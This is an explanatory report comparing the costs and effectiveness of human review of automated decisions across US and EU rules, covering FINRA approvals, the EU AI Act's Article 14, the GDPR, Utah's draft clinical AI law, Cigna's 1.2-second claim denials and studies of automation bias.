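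The state board for engineers and surveyors began investigating Jones in December 2018 and warned him in June 2019 that he was practising surveying illegally. According to the Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that represented him, the board has taken similar action against at least half a dozen drone companies since 2018. Jones stopped developing his mapping business and sued in 2021, arguing that the restriction violated his right to free speech because a map is information.

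He lost in the trial court and again on appeal in May 2024. Judge Wynn (2024), in *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the law regulates professional conduct and affects speech only incidentally. The court therefore applied a relaxed test, under which the state had to show a substantial interest and a rule that reasonably fit that interest, but did not need specific evidence or the least restrictive solution.

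The panel considered three factors to decide whether the law targeted conduct or speech: maps with measurements have economic and legal consequences, Jones would sell them privately rather than speak in a public place, and nobody suggested that the state was suppressing an unpopular opinion. The same court had earlier struck down a licence requirement for tour guides in Charleston, whose talks on public streets carry no such consequences.

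The judges had reason to worry about errors. Jones's own expert agreed that a faulty map could mislead a client about how much fencing to buy, or affect the neighbours if it concerned a boundary. When the lawyers asked how clients would be protected without a licensing law, the expert agreed that the answer was "buyer beware". Wynn cites a Massachusetts case in which a court ordered the owners of a condominium building to remove part of it because it extended 13.2 inches onto the land next door.

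However, Jones did not want to mark legal boundaries. The court acknowledged that a disclaimer might have been enough to prevent misunderstandings, but it left that choice to the state. Someone with only a high-school education needs at least seven years of experience under a licensed surveyor, an apprenticeship and two exams to qualify, which is a lot of training for estimating the size of a gravel pile.

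The law lets unlicensed operators do some work. Jones may still sell aerial photographs, and the board said it would not pursue him for drawing approximate property lines on marketing images that contain no measurable data. An unlicensed person may also do surveying as an employee or assistant under a licensed surveyor's responsible charge. A drone company could therefore offer maps by employing a surveyor, but the maps would cost at least as much to produce as the surveyor's time.

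The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026 (*Order List*, 2026). It also turned down a California challenge to a surveying law that day. The refusal does not approve the lower court's reasoning, but it leaves the Fourth Circuit's decision in force in five states from Maryland to South Carolina.

AI companies will find it hard to use free-speech claims to avoid licensing laws like North Carolina's, which applies to a map with measurable data whether a person or a program made the measurements. Wynn notes that several other appeals courts apply an even more lenient test to rules on professional conduct. The Institute for Justice has had more success in the Fifth Circuit, where judges held that Mississippi's surveying requirements were not automatically exempt from free-speech review. The state's board later dropped its case against a mapping company.

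### Brokers' advertisements

The clearest rule on individual approval in finance concerns marketing. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires a registered principal, a manager qualified to supervise others, to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. A retail communication is any written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days.

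The rule has exceptions for posts in interactive online forums and for messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. Messages to 25 people or fewer count as correspondence. The firm must supervise correspondence but may choose the method, such as checking a sample.

Suppose an AI system sends marketing to 10,000 customers, and a principal who costs $150 an hour spends six minutes on each approval.

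| What the system sends | Approvals before use | Cost of approval |
|---|---|---|
| One message to everyone | 1 | $15 |
| 100 different messages, each to 100 customers | 100 | $1,500 |
| 10,000 different messages, each to one customer | 0 | none |

The figures assume that the messages differ in more than the recipient's name. The cost is highest when AI tailors messages to groups, which marketers often want. Individual messages don't need prior approval, even though the firm is less likely to notice a bad one. The firm is responsible for the content of every message, whether a person or AI wrote it.

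FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to replace the requirement for a principal's approval before use with a risk-based system, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. Each firm would decide which categories still need approval, based on factors such as the complexity of the product, the qualifications of the writer and whether the message contains performance figures. For everything else, the firm would have to train its staff, monitor their messages and keep evidence that its procedures work. The ban on false or misleading statements would remain.

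According to the notice, firms filed 177,399 retail communications with FINRA from 2023 to 2025. A principal generally has to approve a communication before the firm files it. FINRA's staff found problems in 10% of those filed after first use and 24% of those filed before. The filings are not a random sample, and the notice does not separate minor omissions from serious deception, but the figures show that a principal's approval does not guarantee compliance. They do not measure the full value of principals' reviews, because FINRA cannot say how many bad communications the principals stopped.

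New firms accounted for about four fifths of the roughly 1,080 non-compliant communications that firms filed before use. In their first year, they submitted 1,295 communications, of which 889, or 69%, did not comply, compared with about 6% of the other 3,206. These figures support giving more attention to inexperienced firms, and FINRA proposes to make new firms file their material in advance for a full year from their first filing.

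Comments on the proposal closed on 11 September 2026, and a final rule would need the SEC's approval. The SEC has already approved a separate change to Rule 2210 that will let brokers share targeted returns with investors (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*).

Another approval requirement has already been narrowed. An investment adviser may place one large order for many clients and then tell the broker how to divide the shares among their accounts. FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026) reports that an exception from principal approval will now cover all such allocations, regardless of when the broker receives the instructions. FINRA's reasons include the "limited utility" of this approval in an automated environment.

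### Algorithmic trading

Trading software can send thousands of orders a second, and US law does not require a person to approve each one. If a firm sent a million orders a day and each took a person five seconds to approve, it would need 174 people working eight hours each, and most of the prices would have changed before they approved the orders.

For individual trading orders, U.S. law relies on automatic limits instead of human sign-off. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

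FINRA also requires some of the people who work on trading software to pass an exam and register as securities traders. They include those primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a strategy for trading shares, and those who supervise that work day to day. A programmer who only writes code to someone else's design may not need to register.

These duties are a form of per-system oversight. If they cost a firm $2 million a year and it sends 250 million orders, the cost is 0.8 cents per order.

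Automatic limits can also fail. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for breaking the market access rule. Requiring a person to approve each order would have prevented the loss but made this kind of trading impossible. A working limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the software much earlier at almost no cost per order.

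An advertisement needs a manager's approval and a share order does not, likely because software can easily check an order's price and size against a limit, while judging whether an advertisement is misleading has traditionally needed a person. The trading firm also bears much of the loss from its own faulty orders, so it has a strong incentive to control them. The size of the possible loss does not explain the difference. As AI gets better at judging text, the case for treating advertisements differently weakens.

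### Property valuations

A lender needs to know what a house is worth in case the borrower stops paying. For many mortgages, federal law requires a valuation by an appraiser with a state licence or certification. The appraiser signs a statement that the facts are true to the best of their knowledge, that the analysis is their own and unbiased, and that their fee does not depend on the result. They must also say whether they personally inspected the property and name anyone who gave significant professional help.

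An appraiser may use software to find comparable sales and estimate a value, but must take responsibility for the conclusion. Each property adds to the cost. If the appraiser costs $80 an hour and the lender requires a visit that takes two hours with travel, the visit costs $160 however good the software is. If someone else collects the information and the appraiser needs only an hour at a desk, the appraiser's part costs $80, but the lender must also pay for that person's visit.

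Since 2019, federal bank regulators have exempted most residential transactions of $400,000 or less from the appraisal requirement. The lender must still obtain an evaluation of the property, but a licensed appraiser does not have to sign it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, have their own requirements and waive the appraisal for some loans.

A separate federal rule on automated valuation models took effect in October 2025. Lenders that use these models for certain mortgage decisions must have controls to ensure confidence in the estimates, protect the data from manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest and comply with anti-discrimination law. They must also test a random sample of the results. The rule does not require an appraiser to approve each estimate, so a lender that can lawfully rely on a model alone pays mainly to oversee the model.

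Deciding whether to grant the loan requires no professional licence either. A US lender may let software refuse an application but must give the applicant specific reasons. The EU AI Act classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

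## Does the EU AI Act require a person to approve each decision?

The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can supervise and correct them, and deployers to appoint people to do so. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a watchlist, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU data protection law applies alongside the Act and can require a person's involvement in individual decisions, such as refusing a loan.

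### Which systems are high-risk?

The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product rule covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess that product. Much diagnostic software falls under this rule as a medical device. The other rule covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in eight areas including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The list includes screening job applicants and scoring a person's creditworthiness. Software that rates only companies' finances is not high-risk under the draft.

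A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer. According to the European Commission's draft, a system's class depends on its intended purpose, which a reviewer does not change. A provider may claim an exemption if the system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, for example, but not if it profiles people. A provider also cannot gain an exemption by splitting a system into small parts that together influence the decision. A firm that has someone approve every output must therefore still meet the Act's other oversight duties.

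### What an overseer must be able to do

*Article 14* of the amended EU AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that providers must give overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under point (a), the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. At the bank, the overseer might need to know that the software was trained on data from very few self-employed borrowers. The overseer should also be able to notice if refusals double overnight, which is easier to see in daily totals than in individual applications.

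Point (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency called automation bias. Experiments have found this bias even among trained professionals, but the text does not require proof that overseers resist it.

Point (c) requires the overseer to be able to interpret the output correctly. A credit score of 640 is of little use to an overseer who does not know what risk of default it represents or which facts lowered it.

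Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This gives the overseer power over every loan decision but does not require them to examine each one. The power to reverse an output suggests that the software may sometimes act before a person has looked at the case.

Point (e) requires a way to intervene or to stop the system safely, such as a stop button. If the bank stopped its software, new applications could wait for staff to decide them.

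The fifth paragraph of Article 14 supports the same reading. It requires a person to confirm biometric matches "in addition" to the general measures, which would be unnecessary if those measures already required a person to approve every output.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a required approval to a gate and a power to intervene to a switch. An employee is a gate if a bank's software cannot grant a loan until they click "approve", and has a switch if the software grants the loan unless they object within an hour. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires a switch that works, so an employee who approves everything without looking does not provide the required oversight.

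One person can have both roles, but Baum and Laux warn that someone who has to keep the process running may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest that a second, independent person review the overall pattern of decisions. This would add to the bank's costs, although the second person would not need to read every application.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not require a professional licence or set a minimum number of hours. Requiring authority can still raise the hourly cost, because a junior employee who is not allowed to overturn a refusal would not qualify.

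Deployers may organise their own staff, but they must follow the provider's instructions for use. Article 14 lets the provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. If the instructions call for a person to check each output, the deployer must pay for that check, even though the Act does not generally require it. A provider worried about liability has reason to write strict instructions, because its customers bear most of the cost. Competition might limit this strictness if another provider can show that its system is safe with less review.

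The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

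These duties do not replace other EU or national law, so a hospital still needs a doctor for any diagnosis that national law reserves for doctors.

### When two people must confirm a match

Article 14(5) does require per-case review for remote biometric identification. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify each identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so some of the largest users may avoid the cost.

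Suppose a casino may lawfully scan 20,000 visitors a day for people on a list of banned gamblers, and the software reports 40 matches. If two employees at €30 an hour each spend two minutes on a match, the checks cost €2 per match and €80 a day, or 0.4 cents per visitor. Better software can reduce this cost by reporting fewer false matches, because the rule does not require anyone to review faces that don't match.

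Police who use biometric software to search recordings for a particular suspect must also, with some exceptions, seek authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on the software's output.

Most of the Act's oversight duties add cost per system:

| Duty | Who pays | What the cost mainly depends on |
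|---|---|---|
| Designing the system for oversight | Provider | Number of systems |
| Appointing and training overseers | Deployer | Number of systems and hours of use |
| Monitoring and keeping logs | Deployer | Number of systems |
| Informing people about the use of AI | Deployer | Number of people, though software can send the notices |
| Confirming biometric matches | Deployer | Number of matches acted on |
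| Authorising police searches | Police and the authorising body | Number of searches |

The cost of overseers is not completely fixed, because a bank with more applications will have more anomalies to investigate.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

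Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person in the decision process. EU data protection authorities have said that token involvement is not enough and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. If no exception applies, this amounts to requiring a person to review each case.

In *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much a person must contribute to a decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Having a bank employee who nearly always follows the score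 may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22.

The effect on cost depends on whether an exception applies. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and refuses 20,000, and a proper human review costs €15. If the lender can rely on the contract exception and 5% of the people it refuses ask for a review, it pays €15,000 for 1,000 reviews, or 15 cents per application. If a person had to take part in every refusal, the cost would be €300,000, or €3 per application.

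In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment that would make the contract exception easier to use. At present, an applicant can argue that automation is not "necessary" if the lender has staff who could make the decision. Under the amendment, the lender could rely on the exception even then. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further, permitting most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so a token approval does not exempt a firm from these safeguards. For most decisions, a UK lender's review costs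 will therefore depend on how many people challenge the result.

### When the AI Act's oversight duties begin

The GDPR already applies, but Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

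One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the others for high-risk systems were still in development. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Until such a standard exists for human oversight, each provider has to judge for itself what "effectively" means in Article 14.

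Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the exemption extends to new units of the same model. This could encourage providers to keep selling an old design instead of improving it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

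The amendment also lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including Article 14, for AI in certain regulated products if other EU product law already gives equal or better protection. Some manufacturers could then avoid having to prove the same thing under two laws. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

The amendment weakened the duty to train staff for AI systems in general. Firms must still support their employees' understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 still requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary training and competence.

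### What would oversight cost?

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment based its estimates on a high-risk system that costs about €170,000. It estimated that compliance would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Deployers would also spend time on human oversight, which it valued at €5,000 to €8,000 a year, depending on the use.

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated a higher total of €29,277 a year for one AI model, including €7,764 for human oversight and €10,733 for accuracy and robustness. The total is about 17% of the cost of a €170,000 system. SQ Magazine repeats the estimate in a more recent list of compliance costs.

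At a hypothetical €50 an hour, the Commission's figure of €8,000 pays for 160 hours of oversight a year, or about three hours a week. That may be enough for someone to watch a dashboard and investigate anomalies, but it would not cover reviewing each case at a large bank. Spending three minutes on each of 100,000 loan applications would take 5,000 hours and cost €250,000. The Commission's figure is therefore plausible for a busy system only if people do not review most decisions individually.

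The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the Commission's work to estimate much larger costs for the whole economy, reaching €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and totaling €31 billion over five years. In response to headlines based on these figures, CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the supporting study, pointed out that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems and assumes the firm was not already doing any of the required work.

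The dispute was partly about quality management systems, which can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Ben Mueller included this cost in the study he wrote for the think tank. Commission staff left it out because they believed that most companies making AI already had such systems. Mueller said the debate depended on what share of AI would be high-risk. The impact assessment had assumed 5% to 15%.

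Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the cost of quality management could reduce a smaller firm's profits by 40%. His example was a firm with €10 million in turnover and a 10% profit margin, which would lose €400,000 a year. His estimate is a poor guide to the effect on firms that already have a quality system. The July 2026 amendment also extended a simplified version of the requirement from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones.

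Newer estimates do not settle the question. SQ Magazine puts outside assessment at €10,000 to €40,000 per system, but it reuses the 2021 figure for human oversight. According to research for the UK government, compliance costs leave out wider effects, such as higher prices for consumers or changes in their trust. Firms' actual spending will be hard to measure until the duties apply.

### Can anyone meet the duty in practice?

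A deployer can easily prove that it appointed and trained an overseer, but it is harder to show that this person would notice and correct a mistake. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which draws on 15 interviews, found that the oversight rules were a recurring concern and recommended updating them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who warns that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it can be unclear how a model reached its result.

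*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models this problem formally. Bauer argues that people's ability to override a system is invisible in the system's output and decays when the system works well, because they rarely need to use it. A regulator can check training records but not the ability itself. In the model, a provider can prove that its human backup is real only by promising to pay if the service fails.

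The promise has to be large because the client may not be able to prove the failure. If v is the client's loss and θ is the chance of proving the failure, the payment L covers the loss on average only if

L ≥ v/θ.

For a loss of €10,000 and a 50% chance of proof, the payment must be at least €20,000. If the checker relies on the same AI model as the system it checks, both may miss the same errors, which makes failures harder to prove. If the chance of proof falls to 40%, the payment must rise to €25,000.

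The provider must also be able to afford the payment, and a court must be willing to enforce it. A court that awards no more than the actual loss would reduce the €20,000 to €10,000, which is too little for the promise to work. English courts may enforce a larger sum if it protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human backup as such an interest. Bauer calibrated the model's values instead of estimating them from data. Bauer discloses running a compliance advisory firm.

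The model shows why a contract might fail to prove that oversight works, but its assumption that only a financial promise can prove this seems too strong. A deployer could insert known errors into the overseer's work and count how many the overseer catches. The result would be better evidence than a training certificate, though it would not predict how the overseer would respond to every new kind of failure.

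*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that effective human oversight requires organisations to plan the people, tools and procedures together and evaluate whether they work. It treats human oversight as one layer of safety because people cannot address every risk.

Checking every output may not be the best use of an overseer's time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes four workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check AI grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops explored how people experienced the task, so they are weak evidence on which method catches more errors.

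Individual review is even less practical for AI agents that take many actions in quick succession. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people can help meet Article 14 by setting limits before the agent acts. A bank might let an agent reschedule loan payments of up to €500 but require it to ask a person about anything larger. Baum and Laux add that someone must be able to inspect the agent's behaviour and revise the limits. The cost would depend mainly on how often people have to change the limits and how many requests exceed them. It is less clear who should set the limits, because Article 14 makes the provider responsible for the system's design, while under Article 26 the deployer appoints the overseer.

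## How brief can a required review be, and does it catch errors?

Apart from the federal limit on cervical smears, hardly any of the rules described so far set a minimum review time. In the cost model, review costs s·t·w per case, where s is the share of cases reviewed, t is the time per review and w is the reviewer's hourly cost. A law that requires a licensed person to review every case without saying for how long keeps s at 1 and w high but lets t shrink. At $200 an hour, a 3-minute review costs $10, a 10-second review costs 56 cents and a one-second click costs less than 6 cents.

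### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal records, that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 refusals to pay claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

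The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), was more than a decade old. It checked whether the test or treatment on each claim was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the software marked the claim for refusal, and a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

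Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse's screening and a medical director's review, can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many cheap claims without looking at them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated in an internal presentation that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal, which is less than an ordinary review would have cost. A rule that requires a doctor only for refusals normally gives an insurer a reason to approve cheap claims, but that reason disappears if the doctor's part takes about a second.

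One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. The reporting does not show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong.

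Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and cannot deny anyone care because it runs after treatment. The company later added that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm", in a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025).

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. They argued that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that California law required a licensed physician to make any refusal on those grounds.

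In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that three of the six patients suing Cigna could not pursue their claims about PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that the company had not used it on their bills and they offered no contrary evidence. Drozd also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

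The other patients may still argue that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty under federal benefits law to act in plan members' interests. Cigna had argued that because its medical directors controlled PxDx, they made the decisions. Hilton reports that Drozd found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. Their claim under California law, which does not depend on the plan's wording, also continues.

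The ruling does not set a minimum time for a review. According to Courthouse News, a judge at this stage of a case considers only whether the claims are plausible, and Cigna (2025) has since denied that its decisions on these patients' claims broke federal benefits law. In August 2026 the two sides were still collecting evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut. The court had set the California trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the patients sued.

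### Utah's definition of meaningful review

Some lawmakers are trying to define review more tightly in advance. On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session, which it describes as "not set in stone". According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a review would have to take place before the patient receives the output to count as meaningful. A licensed provider would also have to assess "the specific output for the specific individual" and be free to change or reject it.

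The draft lists five practices that do not count. The table gives a hypothetical cost for each, assuming a clinician who costs $200 an hour and needs 3 minutes for a proper review.

| Practice | s | t | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a 10% sample | 0.1 | 3 minutes | $1.00 |
| Checking every output after it has reached the patient | 1 | 3 minutes | $10.00 |
| Confirming only that the system ran or the form is complete | 1 | 10 seconds | $0.56 |
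| Letting outputs go ahead unless the clinician stops them, if the clinician opens 5% | 0.05 | 3 minutes | $0.50 |
| Giving one clinician 480 outputs in eight hours | 1 | 1 minute | $3.33 |
| Meaningful review | 1 | 3 minutes | $10.00 |

Excluding samples raises s to 1, which multiplies the cost by ten in this example.

Excluding later checks affects s and t less directly. A clinic that reviews every output a day later already has s = 1, but it can leave the reviews for quiet hours. If the review has to come first, clinicians must be available whenever cases arrive. If a clinician spends half the time waiting for cases, the clinic pays for 6 minutes per case, or $20, instead of 3 minutes.

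If checking that a form is complete doesn't count as review, t rises, because the clinician has to consider the medical content. A clerk could do the completeness check.

Excluding outputs that go ahead by default raises s further. A reviewer who has an hour to object can let most cases pass without opening them, but the draft requires a decision on each case. In Baum and Laux's terms, Utah would require a gate, while they read the EU AI Act as requiring a switch.

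The last exclusion raises t by ruling out review by a clinician who has too many outputs to review, too little time or too little information. It comes closest to describing what happened at Cigna. Meeting the information requirement can take longer than reading the output if the clinician has to open the patient's record to judge the case. The draft does not set a minimum number of minutes, so a regulator or court would have to decide how much time is too little. The evidence may be easy to get, since companies often track how many cases each reviewer handles. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of each director's PxDx case count.

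The draft would still allow systems to act without meaningful review, but only under a temporary agreement with the state, such as the one Doctronic's renewal pilot already uses. The pilot could therefore go ahead with its plan to move to reviewing a 10% sample. For systems without such an agreement, the draft would require review of every case, however accurate the AI became.

### California's definition of human involvement

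California's privacy regulator defined human involvement in rules it completed in 2025. The rules apply to businesses that use software to make significant decisions about people, for example on loans, housing or jobs, and those businesses must comply from January 2027. Software counts as automated decision-making technology only if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business avoids that label if a person is involved who

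- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

Reviews take longer under the rules because reviewers must consider other information besides the score. Unlike Utah's draft, the rules do not require reviewers to hold a licence, so their wages can be much lower.

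Businesses can also leave humans out of the decision. They must then tell people about the technology, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out, although they may be able to offer an appeal to a person instead. As under the GDPR, reviewing only the decisions that people challenge would cost a lender far less than reviewing every application. Most large lenders would therefore probably automate the decisions, so California's definition of human involvement sets a minimum cost only for firms that want to avoid the duties on automated decisions.

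### Do reviewers catch errors?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which most of the evidence suggested people could not do reliably. He also worried that oversight could make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to front-line staff. He proposed that agencies show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. The two newer definitions improve on many of the policies he studied because they specify what the reviewer must do, but neither requires testing whether the reviewer catches errors.

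Having enough time to review seems to matter. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

But reviewers with plenty of time can still accept a machine's mistakes. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for ruptures of a knee ligament on MRI scans, with and without AI help. AI help raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, so errors fell from 12.8 to 3.6 per 100 scans. They were still a weak safeguard against the AI's mistakes. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), who ran the experiment, traced 45.5% of the errors made with AI help, or about 1.6 per 100 scans, to automation bias.

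A more recent trial tested whether physicians trained to use AI are still misled by its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases along with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received sound advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The errors were far more frequent than in a good medical product, which could have made the physicians more suspicious than usual.

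Giving physicians a better diagnosis also does not guarantee that they will use it. In a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, which is now an old model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

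Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that combining people and AI with little thought to the design often gives worse results than using the stronger of the two alone. They rely partly on Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) analysis of 106 experiments, in which combining the two tended to improve results when people were better at the task and worsen them when the AI was better. Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's language models, and their results varied widely.

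### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer who changes the AI's output can correct a mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one. As before, let p be the chance that the AI is wrong and d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. Let f be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. The error rate after review is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f.

Review reduces the number of errors only if

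f < p·d/(1 − p).

If the AI is wrong in 17% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of those errors, review helps as long as the reviewer introduces errors into fewer than about 10% of the correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the limit is about 0.5%, or one correct answer in 200. As the AI improves, a reviewer who still corrects half of its errors must therefore introduce errors into a smaller share of correct answers for review to help.

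In some areas of medicine, AI already does much better than the physicians who might review it. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

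The physicians in this study could use reference materials. Margondai and colleagues point out that physicians in an earlier version, from 2025, could not use search engines or consult colleagues, and averaged 20%. Access to references may explain some of the improvement, but the AI still scored higher. Hospitals normally send the hardest cases to specialists, so comparing the AI with generalists probably exaggerates its advantage over the best available doctor.

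The study compared physicians with AI and did not test physicians who review AI. If the physicians had replaced the AI's diagnosis with their own in every hard case, the error rate would have risen from 17% to 64%. A sensible reviewer would change far fewer diagnoses, but would need to recognise which ones are wrong. A physician who would have reached the right diagnosis only 36% of the time may not be able to do that, but could still check specific things, such as whether the patient is allergic to the proposed drug.

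### What reviewers can still contribute

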